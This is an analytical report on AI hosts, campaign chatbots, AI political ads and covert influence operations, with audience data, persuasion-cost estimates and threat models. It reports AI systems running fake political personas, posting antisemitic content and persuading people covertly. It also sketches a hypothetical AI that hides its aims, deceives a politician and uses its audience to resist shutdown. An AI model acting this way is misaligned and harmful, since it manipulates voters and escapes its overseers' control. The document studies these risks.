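Shimabukuro reports Andon's listening and revenue figures from 14 May to 7 July. Dividing the listening hours by the 1,296 hours in those 54 days gives the average audience at any one time.

| Station | Listening hours | Average listeners at a time | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies (Claude) | 11,200 | 8.6 | $2,662 |
| Backlink Broadcast (Gemini) | 9,700 | 7.5 | $1,948 |
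| OpenAIR (GPT) | 4,300 | 3.3 | $586 |
| Grok and Roll Radio (Grok) | 2,400 | 1.9 | $505 |
| All four | 27,600 | 21.3 | $5,701 |

An average of 21 listeners across four stations is very small, especially after coverage in the technology press. The audience varied over time, since many people presumably tuned in during the first few days and then left. Sessions on the Claude station averaged 18.5 minutes, which implies about 36,000 sessions. Many must have been repeat visits or people trying the station once.

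The Claude host often mentioned individual listeners and became warmer, while the GPT host engaged with listeners less and came third. This fits the evidence that friendliness helps a host keep an audience, but supports it only weakly because the stations differed in many other ways.

The agents also did little to find listeners. They could buy advertisements, write software and email people, but they spent most of their income on more songs. A human station manager with the same tools would probably have spent some of it on promotion. More capable models may do the same, in which case these audience figures would be a poor guide to how many listeners autonomous hosts can attract in future.

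No one measured whether the stations changed anyone's beliefs. Andon did not survey listeners before and after they tuned in, and it had no comparison group. The audience would have been large enough to study. The Fox News viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN watched roughly 7,600 hours of it in total, just over a quarter of the listening time that Andon recorded. But a trial would have had to randomly assign people to the stations, and Andon was testing whether AI could run a business.

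### Presenters with people in charge

AI presenters on established stations can reach far more people, but they are much less autonomous. Odelia, on Radio Tel Aviv, presents a two-hour programme in a prime slot every weekday. Google's Gemini drafts the scripts, and a human editor revises them. According to the project's own account, Odelia went six months without missing a show and drew positive interest from listeners and sponsors, but the account includes no audience figure that can be compared with those of other stations.

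Several European broadcasters give synthetic voices more airtime. Absolut Radio AI in Germany runs around the clock, an AI voice called Anni presents in the afternoon on the Finnish national station Loop, and Radio Lozärn broadcasts across Switzerland. Shimabukuro points out that the software behind these services is designed for station staff, who remain in charge. National availability is also weak evidence of how many people listen.

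HIPTHER.FM, an internet station launched in July 2026 for the gaming and technology industries, is more automated. On weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., its software turns headlines into hourly news bulletins, and two synthetic hosts called Marcus and Nova link the items. The people who chose the news feeds still largely determine its agenda. An operator could slant such a station by changing the list of feeds, without changing the hosts' instructions.

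### Entertainers, podcasts and ghost creators

Neuro-sama is probably the best evidence that an AI personality can attract a large and devoted audience. She is an animated character on the streaming site Twitch, where she plays games, sings and answers viewers in real time. A programmer known as Vedal created her and launched her current streams in December 2022. At the start of 2025 the channel set a Twitch record for a "hype train", a burst of subscriptions and tips.

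Neuro-sama generates her words live, so she is much more autonomous than Odelia. But Vedal decides the show's content, filters what she can say and often appears alongside her. Their relationship is part of the appeal, so the channel's success does not show that an AI could have built the same audience alone. In January 2023, Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks for hateful conduct, after Neuro-sama made remarks doubting the Holocaust. As with Gemini's marching song, an AI host said something to an audience that its operator did not want, before anyone could stop it.

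Inception Point AI, which mass-produces podcasts with synthetic hosts, told The Hollywood Reporter in September 2025 that it had about 5,000 shows and released some 3,000 episodes a week. Each episode cost a dollar or less to make and could turn a profit with about 20 listeners. The company reported 10 million downloads over the previous two years. Its staff of eight could not have checked 3,000 episodes a week carefully, so many must have gone out with little or no editing.

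These figures matter for persuasion because they change which programmes are worth making. An AI presenter can continue indefinitely with only 20 listeners, whereas a human would soon give up. But the AI presenter will have hardly any influence unless thousands of others are promoting the same idea.

Semafor reported in September 2026 on "ghost creators", who hide their use of AI by paying actors to perform AI scripts. This is roughly the reverse of Odelia, whose voice is synthetic but whose words a person has approved. Ghost creators may be able to use AI to produce scripts quickly without losing viewers who dislike AI hosts, since those viewers have no obvious reason to avoid an actor. A disclosure rule that depends on a synthetic voice would not apply to ghost creators.

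### Grok's replies on X

Grok is the AI personality with the most obvious political reach. It has its own account on X, Elon Musk's social network. Millions of people can tag it there, for example to settle an argument, and it replies in public without anyone approving each reply. Unlike a talk-show host, however, Grok mostly discusses subjects that users choose.

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in total. Other users can read the replies too, so many more people probably saw the fact-checks than requested them.

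The same researchers ran a survey experiment in which AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. This experiment comes closest to measuring belief change for an AI personality in wide use, but participants had to read the fact-check, whereas on X they could have scrolled past it.

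In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about something else. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The episode shows that a single edit can put one subject into a very large number of conversations at once, which no newspaper owner could do with a staff of human journalists.

In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it named Hitler when a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

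There is no good evidence on whether these Grok posts made anyone more antisemitic. Many of the people who saw them were already extremists or were sharing them in disgust. Because the posts became news around the world, many more people heard that Grok had praised Hitler than read the posts. The coverage drew a great deal of attention to the subject but probably did little for Grok's credibility.

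| AI personality | Who controls the words | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Andon FM | The AI, without approval | About 21 listeners at a time across four stations |
| Odelia | The AI drafts and a person edits | Two hours each weekday; no comparable audience figure |
| Neuro-sama | The AI speaks live, within its creator's format and filters | Large enough to set a Twitch record for subscriptions and tips |
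| Inception Point AI's podcasts | The AI, with few staff to check it | About 10 million downloads in two years, across thousands of shows |
| Grok on X | The AI, on subjects that users mostly choose | Probably most of about 22 million interactions in eight months |

In the table, more autonomy does not always mean a smaller audience. Andon's hosts and Grok both speak without approval, but Grok appears inside an app that people already open every day, while Andon's hosts had to attract people to a new website.

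### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI heavily before the midterm elections of November 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. Spending on these ads had reached $80 million, most of it in support of Republicans (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October, the count had risen to 220 ads and spending to $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

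The final figure was higher still, at $187 million. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 election cycle, and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The increase is so large mostly because campaigns must have spent only about $60,000 in 2024. The $187 million is a minimum, because researchers can easily miss AI in an advertisement that does not mention it.

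Campaigns had spent over $7 billion on advertising by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), so the $187 million spent on AI-made advertisements was less than 3% of the total. That $187 million is what campaigns paid to show the advertisements. AI made them cheaper to produce but did not lower the price of airtime.

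These advertisements are a poor test of AI's persuasive power, because the laboratory results that worry people come mostly from conversations, whereas these are 30-second films that can't respond to the viewer. There is no obvious reason why AI-generated images would add much to the usual small effect of a political advertisement, unless they convince viewers of an event that never happened.

More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI, according to a report described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame inconsistent disclosure on the patchwork of state laws.

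In a survey reported by FiftyPlusOne, a political news site, 20% of Republican political consultants thought it ethical to make a whole advertisement with AI and not tell the public, compared with 11% of Democratic and 6% of nonpartisan consultants. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68%, 56% and 41%. The greater acceptance among Republican consultants may partly explain why their side spent so much more.

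The consultants' trade association also tested AI disclaimers on real and fake videos, and its research suggests that synthetic advertisements might backfire. If the disclaimer is what makes them backfire, campaigns have an incentive to leave it out, and most apparently did.

### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns also had AI talk to voters individually, the approach that has worked best in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he described himself as "pretty against AI". Campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging people. The software can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about. Only some campaigns use it to try to change voters' minds.

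*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded. Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Before an election to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, an organisation called Defend Our Courts used a virtual assistant to support the candidate Chris Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million people whom it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded, Wisconsin Public Radio reports. A company that sells such services puts the reply rate at 5–10%, and estimates that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The company has an interest in reporting a high figure, but it may also have used lists of people who already knew the candidate.

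The effect of a campaign chatbot depends on how many people reply to it. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters about a road toll and 1.7% reply. If the chatbot moved all 1,700 of them by 13 points, as much as AI did in the experiments with expert debaters, the average among the 100,000 would move by 0.22 points. If only the people who stayed for an hour moved that far, the average would move by 0.02 to 0.04 points. If 10% replied and all of them moved 13 points, the average would move by 1.3 points.

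Even these figures may be too high. People who answer a political text may be existing supporters, or opponents who enjoy an argument, and few people in either group could still be persuaded. The calculation does leave out anyone who was influenced by the first message but didn't reply, though a single text message probably has very little effect.

Each additional text costs very little, so a campaign could benefit despite a low reply rate, even if the texts persuaded only one recipient in a thousand. In Wisconsin, that would have been 1,100 votes, enough to decide a very close election but not a typical one. The campaign would also have kept the answers of the 10,000 people who told it what they cared about.

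### What the election results can show

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had been changing minds on a large scale, the election results should have shown it. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, so they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He adds that campaigns admitted the advertisements had not been very effective.

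The party that bought most of the AI advertisements fell short of its polls, which is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. That result would be surprising if the advertisements had moved millions of voters by ten points. The timing also suits this argument, because an advertisement's effect fades within days and campaigns increased their spending on AI advertisements late in October.

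But no one can isolate a small or moderate effect in these results. AI advertisements were less than 3% of all advertising, and voters were also reacting to the economy, the president and the candidates. If the advertisements had gained the Republicans half a point, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden the gain. Pollsters have missed by similar margins in elections without any AI advertising, usually because they reached the wrong mix of voters.

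The polls would also have picked up any effect that came before the last interviews, so the gap between polls and results measures only what changed after those interviews. Democrats used AI as well. Parsi's texts and those for Taylor both came from their side, although the sums were probably much smaller.

Campaigns could learn much more about whether AI texting works by leaving a random sample of voters off their texting lists. American voter files record who turned out, and a follow-up survey could ask voters on and off the lists how they voted. Rick Perry's campaign agreed to something similar with television advertising in 2006. Until a campaign does this with a chatbot and publishes the result, claims that AI texting works or fails will rest mostly on reply rates and anecdotes from people who sell it.

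### Covert influence operations

Governments and private companies have also used AI to run networks of fake accounts. Investigators often grade such operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which the analyst Ben Nimmo published in 2020.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
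| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence |

OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations in May 2024. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations it described scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. Some of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering them.

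By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, including propagandists, scammers and hacking groups, and had concluded that most were using AI to speed up methods they already had. This fits the idea that AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce without attracting more attention to it.

The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes people's beliefs. A category 1 operation could persuade every member of a small online group, and a category 4 operation might reach the newspapers only because journalists exposed it as fake. The scale is most useful for ruling out mass persuasion, since an operation that almost nobody saw cannot have changed many minds.

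In the spring of 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to manage more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote material for these accounts and decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the operators seem to have been aiming for long-term relationships instead.

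These personas were more like AI hosts than the usual spam accounts are, because they had stable identities and an AI chose many of their actions. The number of interactions shows that they could get some attention, but not how many people changed their minds. An interaction may have been only a fake account liking a real person's post.

Not all covert accounts serve governments. Tadepalli cites an investigation by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that an unknown account with a glib one-line argument has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject. That is plausible for a single post, but hundreds of accounts might make an opinion look more common than it is. Nobody seems to have tested whether these did.

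### Successes that nobody would see

The known operations are not a fair sample of all operations. OpenAI and Anthropic can detect misuse of their own models, but they cannot see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Investigators are also more likely to notice careless operators, such as those who leave a chatbot's error message in a post, than skilful ones, whose accounts would look like those of ordinary people with opinions.

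This weakens the conclusion that covert AI persuasion never works, though less so for national operations, because material that reaches the news or changes policy is visible even if its origin is hidden. Small, well-targeted operations are much easier to miss. For example, an AI persona that spent a year in a local residents' group and gradually turned it against a road toll would leave little for an investigator to find.

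Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post well over a thousand comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling the forum's users. According to their draft results, users credited the AI accounts with changing their view three to six times as often as they credited human commenters. The researchers decided not to publish after strong criticism of the study's ethics.

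The experiment shows that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory who don't know it is an AI. But users of that forum have asked strangers to change their minds and promised to read the replies, so they are more willing to listen than almost any other audience.

### Whether attention is the bottleneck

Tadepalli thinks the gap between experiments and real campaigns exists because AI systems can win an argument but "can't make you listen". Participants in experiments have already agreed to listen, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to open the door. Participants also tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source and, he suspects, don't hold their opinions very strongly.

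In 2023, the AI and news researcher Felix Simon and his colleagues Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier similarly argued that the supply of misinformation already far exceeded what people wanted to read, so making more of it with AI would have little effect. People get most of their news from a few familiar sources, and more material elsewhere does not change that.

The evidence from AI in use mostly supports the argument that AI's persuasive power is limited by whether people pay attention. Andon's hosts could talk all day, but they averaged about five listeners per station. Campaign chatbots could hold a persuasive conversation, but about 98% of voters did not start one. The Reddit experiment also fits the argument, because it reported large effects among people who had already agreed to pay attention.

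However, the argument only covers AI personalities that must get attention from people who have not offered it. Neuro-sama's viewers come to her, and people on X tag Grok because they want its answer. Tadepalli also sets aside the possibility of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, which would not need to ask for attention. The bottleneck hardly exists for the owner of a popular app, who can place an AI personality in front of millions of people with a software update.

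Holding people's attention doesn't always persuade them. The covert chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues had people's attention for eight weeks, and the AI in the Trump–Harris experiment had it for a whole conversation, yet neither changed people's views much. An AI that holds attention may still face listeners with firm opinions, and may lose those listeners if it argues too often.

Tadepalli's stronger claim, that AI persuasion in experiments does not translate into the real world, goes further than the evidence, because there have so far been few real attempts to use an AI's main strength, the long conversation full of facts, on people who are willing to have it. A better test would be a popular AI entertainer that began to argue for a cause. It would already have an audience, so researchers would only need to measure how many viewers changed their minds and how many left.

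## What the evidence implies for influence at scale

A network of 1,000 AI hosts could move a national vote by about one percentage point on generous assumptions, but on cautious ones it would win about 60 votes in a country of 50 million voters. Uncertainty about how many people would listen accounts for half of this gap.

### Three worked scenarios

Suppose a country of 50 million voters holds a referendum on road tolls, everyone votes, and AI hosts campaign against the tolls. A town of 100,000 voters holds a similar referendum of its own. The number of votes a host wins is roughly:

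votes won = audience × effect per person × share persisting × share not offset by rivals

The effect per person is the rise in the share of listeners who oppose the tolls, measured at the peak of the host's influence. The share persisting is the fraction of that rise that remains on polling day. The last term accounts for listeners won back by rival hosts and campaigns.

Every input in this table is an assumption, and the evidence behind some of them is thin.

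| Assumed input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience of a small station | 250 | 5,000 | Andon FM's stations averaged fewer than nine listeners at a time, but an established local station could do much better |
| Audience of a large talk show | 1 million | 4 million | 2% and 8% of voters |
| Audience of 1,000 channels | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 or 10,000 listeners each, with no overlap |
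| Effect per person | 1 point | 10 points | Eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion; a little less than one open conversation with a persuasive AI |
| Share persisting | 15% | 75% | What remained of a conversation's effect after ten months; a guess for a host who is still on air and renewing the effect |
| Share not offset by rivals | 40% | 80% | Guesses, because hardly any experiment includes a rival |

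In the high case, 6% of listeners change their vote (10% × 75% × 80%). In the low case, 0.06% do, or six in every 10,000.

| Scenario | Votes won, low case | Votes won, high case | High case as a share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small station | Less than 1 | 300 | 0.3 points in the town |
| Large talk show | 600 | 240,000 | 0.5 points nationally |
| Network of 1,000 channels | 60 | 600,000 | 1.2 points nationally |

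Audience size matters most for the network. The inputs multiply, so the larger audience alone would raise the network's low case from 60 votes to 6,000. The larger effect per person alone would raise it to 600, slower fading to 300 and weaker rivals to 120. Audience size also matters most for the small station. For the large talk show, which already has its listeners, the effect per person matters most.

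The high cases assume that every input is favorable at once, which is unlikely. A ten-point effect is plausible for a toll that people have barely thought about, but one point is more realistic for a famous candidate. Using one point instead of ten cuts the network's best result from 600,000 votes to 60,000. The inputs also affect one another. A host that campaigns harder may lose listeners, and a network with 10 million listeners would probably provoke its opponents into building their own.

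### When one percentage point matters

A voter who switches sides in a referendum takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so a one-point gain changes the margin by two points. The network's best result would overturn a 51–49 defeat but not a 55–45 one. Fox News probably added less than a point to the Republican vote share in 2000, and that was probably enough to decide the election.

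Operators rarely know in advance which contests will be that close, but they don't need to if they keep a network on air for years, because it will already have an audience when a close vote comes.

If average support for a toll rises from 30 to 31 on a 100-point scale, by contrast, no government is likely to behave differently.

Even when no close vote is at stake, a small shift can matter if the behaviour is rare and dangerous. If a host persuaded 1% of its 4 million listeners to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, 40,000 more people would be unprotected, yet a normal opinion poll might not detect the change. If the behaviour were political violence, the same 1% would be a disaster. Experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence about such cases, because ethical researchers don't try to cause them.

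### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuasion by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the lasting effect of doing so. They ran small advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms to find out what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 reward.

| Method | Cost per contact | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
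|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey platform | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The sums are correct, but the assumptions behind the comparison strongly favour the chatbot. In the survey experiment, the human video and the chatbot each had an effect of about 5 points after a month. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey. Chen and colleagues then applied the lowest answer, 1%, to the video and left the chatbot's effect at 100%. They acknowledge that this may overstate how well the chatbot would do.

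The median expert's answer was 14%, which means the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot is cheaper only if an advertisement keeps less than about 2% of the effect it had in the survey. This is possible, since real campaigns often have very small effects, but then the chatbot would presumably lose some of its effect too.

The models in these experiments were also weaker than current ones. A more persuasive AI would cost less per voter, but it would still have to get people to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If 130 million Americans saw it and responded at the same rate, that would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

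Each unpaid conversation cost $3.68. Almost all of that was spent on getting someone's attention, and only 5 cents went to running the AI. If the AI were free, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $73.

A host that people enjoy has an advantage because listeners return without anyone paying for each visit. But cheap production helps its competitors just as much. If AI doubles the number of shows and people spend the same number of hours listening, the average audience per show halves.

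### Six threat models

A threat model sets out who could cause harm, how, and what would have to be true for them to succeed. In the table, the required reach is the number of regular listeners needed to move a national vote by one point in the country of 50 million. With the high-case inputs, it is about 8.3 million.

| Threat | Actor | Route | Required reach | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
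| One popular host | Its owner, or someone who takes control of it | A trusted entertainer starts to promote a cause | About 8 million regular listeners | Fans stay when the show becomes political |
| Thousands of niche hosts | One company, party or state | Each channel adapts the same cause to its own audience | About 8,000 listeners on each of 1,000 channels | So many new shows can find listeners |
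| Covert personas | A state, party or contractor | Fake accounts make an opinion look common | Enough accounts to seem like a majority in many communities | People change their minds because strangers seem to agree |
| Private conversation | A campaign, seller or extremist group | The broadcast attracts people and a chatbot argues with them | Several million people willing to chat | More than a few per cent accept the invitation |
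| Shared bias | Nobody intends it | Independent hosts on one model all lean the same way | Most of the public, because each host's effect would be slight | The bias survives different instructions and personas |
| An AI with its own aims | The AI | It earns trust and then uses it selectively | Millions of listeners, or a few powerful ones | The AI has stable aims and can hide them |

Swaying a national vote is a demanding test of influence, but most of these actors could do serious damage in a town, a profession or a religious community with far fewer listeners.

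### One host or thousands

A popular AI host is the simplest threat because it already has an audience. An operator who changes the subject risks losing listeners who came for football or video games. An attacker could take over a successful host's instructions for a few days before a vote, leaving little time for the effect to fade or for anyone to reply.

Thousands of niche hosts could reach people whom no single show would attract. Their owner could give anglers, nurses and lorry drivers different reasons to oppose the toll, and few listeners would hear more than one version. But finding an audience for each show is difficult. Inception Point AI's 5,000 or so shows had 10 million downloads over two years, or about 20 per show each week. If this is typical, 1,000 such channels would fall short of even the low case above. An owner with a recommendation system or an advertising budget could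 reach more people, though advertising would use up much of the money saved by using AI.

### Manufactured agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes a more covert approach. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

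Older networks of fake accounts posted similar messages at similar times, which made them fairly easy to detect. In an AI swarm, each persona could have its own slang, posting schedule and history. The swarm could also identify which communities matter, test many versions of a message and remain in a group for years.

Schroeder and colleagues are mainly worried about synthetic consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If 30 members of a parents' group separately complain about the toll, a reader may reasonably treat their complaints as 30 pieces of evidence, but if one operator runs all 30 accounts, the complaints are one piece at most. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea to Africa and suggests operators could combine names, clothing, regional references and religious symbols to make personas look like members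 of a particular community.

A swarm needs less attention from each person than a talk show does, because a reader only has to notice that many people agree. But neither article measures how far a swarm would change opinions, and Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional.

In the best-known precedent, the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI would remove some of the limits of that human-run operation. AI would certainly make accounts cheaper to run, but it is less clear that it would get their posts in front of people who weren't already looking for such material.

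Recent operations seem to have had similar trouble. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute that claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. The campaign was unusually elaborate but appears to have reached fairly small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans might hold that view anyway, which makes fake support for it hard to spot and its effect hard to measure.

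### From the broadcast to a private chat

A host that invites listeners to message it could combine a large audience with the long, detailed conversations that have worked best in experiments. Suppose the broadcast moves every listener by 1 point and a conversation moves each participant by 13. If 2% of listeners accept the invitation, the conversations add only 0.26 points to the audience's average. They add more than the broadcast does once about 8% accept.

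About 1–2% of voters replied to unsolicited texts in two recent campaigns, but a host's fans would presumably respond more often than strangers. The invitation also affects who takes part, since those who accept may be the host's most loyal followers, who already agree, or lonely or anxious people who are easier to exploit. A seller or an extremist group might need only a few recruits, so a 2% response could be more than enough.

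Private conversations are also much harder to scrutinise. If a host lies about the toll on air, an opponent can record the programme and reply, but outsiders cannot easily find out if it privately tells 10,000 people 10,000 slightly different things.

### A bias that nobody chose

Hosts with different owners could still have a common slant if they all use the same model. A developer might change this slant by accident in an update, and every host would change on the same day.

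Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests how such a bias might work. In it, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes while a biased AI suggested text, and the suggestions moved their beliefs by 13 points. Fewer than 30% noticed the bias. Writing is more involving than listening to the radio, so an AI host with the same slant would probably have a smaller effect.

Rivals may also do less to offset a shared bias than to offset an open campaign. Someone who switches hosts to get a second opinion may hear the same opinion again. But owners' instructions could easily override the bias, since a conservative station and a progressive one would give the model opposite instructions on most political subjects. A shared bias seems more likely to survive on subjects that owners don't think to mention, such as how much to trust AI companies.

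### An AI with aims of its own

The most speculative threat is an AI that uses its audience for goals that neither its owner nor its developer gave it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that it is wrong to picture such an AI as a clever salesman. In its main example, an AI that has long given a politician excellent advice falsely claims that a trusted adviser is disloyal. A staff member's remark, a think-tank report and letters from constituents all seem to confirm the claim, but each depends on the same AI. The politician has little reason to check this claim more carefully than the many true ones.

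An AI radio host could earn trust by being right about traffic and the weather every morning for a year. It might then influence listeners without lying, by repeatedly choosing true stories that favour its aims. People have a poor record of noticing errors in AI conversations, which makes it more plausible that they would miss this slant.

The essay assumes that AIs are better than humans at every task people can do remotely and that different AIs cooperate with one another. It does not expect them to convince people of absurdities. No one has shown that a current AI host has hidden political aims. Andon's Claude station took up a cause nobody had assigned to it, but it did so openly, after reading a news story.

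Lying in a public broadcast would also be risky for such an AI, because some listeners would know the facts and could record the evidence. Deceiving a few influential people in private would be safer. The audience might be more useful as a source of money, volunteers or public sympathy, for example if the AI's owner decided to shut it down.

### Why persuasion might soon get much stronger

In about three years, AI has gone from matching ordinary people in persuasion experiments to beating champion debaters. General improvements in training seem to have produced much of this gain, so companies did not have to aim for it. A company that did aim for persuasion could learn from millions of conversations. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, pointed out that human propagandists had to learn from slow and unreliable feedback, whereas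 software could learn constantly from a whole population.

Experiments may also understate what current models can do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o. When OpenAI's contractors rated its written arguments, it did better than about 78% of human writers. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit, accounts using the model did better than 98% of users. The two tests measured different things, so the gap is only suggestive. But some of the Reddit accounts lied about who they were, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor, and no ethics committee would stop propagandists from doing the same.

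Nearly all the experiments test arguments, but powerful people often influence others by building relationships, deciding which information others see and making some opinions seem respectable. AI systems could do all of this as people rely on them in more parts of their lives. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so a popular assistant would not need to advertise to find an audience.

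The improvement wouldn't have to be large, either. In the scenarios above, doubling the effect per person doubles the number of votes, and a campaign slightly better than its opponent's can win every close contest.

### Why attention, rivals and distrust might hold it down

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the hard one.

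Rivals will have AI too. If both sides of the toll campaign use equally persuasive hosts, many of their effects will cancel out, even if both hosts are far more persuasive than any human. People may also learn to discount an AI that argues for something, as they already discount advertisements, and ask whom it works for before they listen to its facts.

Bengio and colleagues add that people have more reason to be careful in real life than in an experiment, because being wrong has worse consequences. They report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. Linch also gives real-world evidence more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is still between that of an average person and an average professional.

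Limited attention is a strong reason to doubt that AI will persuade millions of strangers through texts, fake accounts or unknown podcasts in the next election or two, but a much weaker reason to doubt the influence of AI systems that people already consult for other purposes. Competition protects people less where one side controls the main platform or the government silences its opponents. If distrust of AI leads people to distrust all unfamiliar sources, it will hurt honest newcomers as well as propagandists.

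### What safety frameworks cover

Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness, from rational persuasion, in which people accept honest arguments that they can examine. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. An AI host that gives only the facts that favour its cause would be hard to classify. The report finds limited evidence of effective manipulation in the real world and mixed evidence for every proposed remedy, and it makes no policy recommendations.

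AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's main framework used to include persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that in April 2025 the company decided to handle persuasion instead through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three other areas, including biological and chemical weapons. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected to the change.

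Persuasion has since partly returned to OpenAI's risk frameworks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and explicitly mentions election interference. OpenAI defines tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

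Such monitoring would miss campaigns that run open-weight models privately. The framework's numerical examples of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, are also a poor fit for a slow change in public opinion. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the reasons she gives concern hacking, not persuasion.

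Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google would then have to show that its safeguards make an external release acceptably safe. It recommends protecting such a model from theft as strongly as one that helps with cyberattacks, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly enough for society to respond.

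Google also describes this threshold as exploratory. Its definition covers changes "over the course of interactions with the model", which suits a chatbot better than a host whose listeners never reply. Google DeepMind (2026) compares people who talk to an AI with people who are given the same subject without one. It measures whether the AI changes what people think and do, and how often it uses manipulative tactics. A company could run a similar test on a month of programmes, but neither framework requires it.

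### Safeguards and warning signs

A rule that addresses one threat may do nothing about another. For example, labelling every synthetic voice would not affect covert personas that only write, and would not reveal that 1,000 channels have the same owner.

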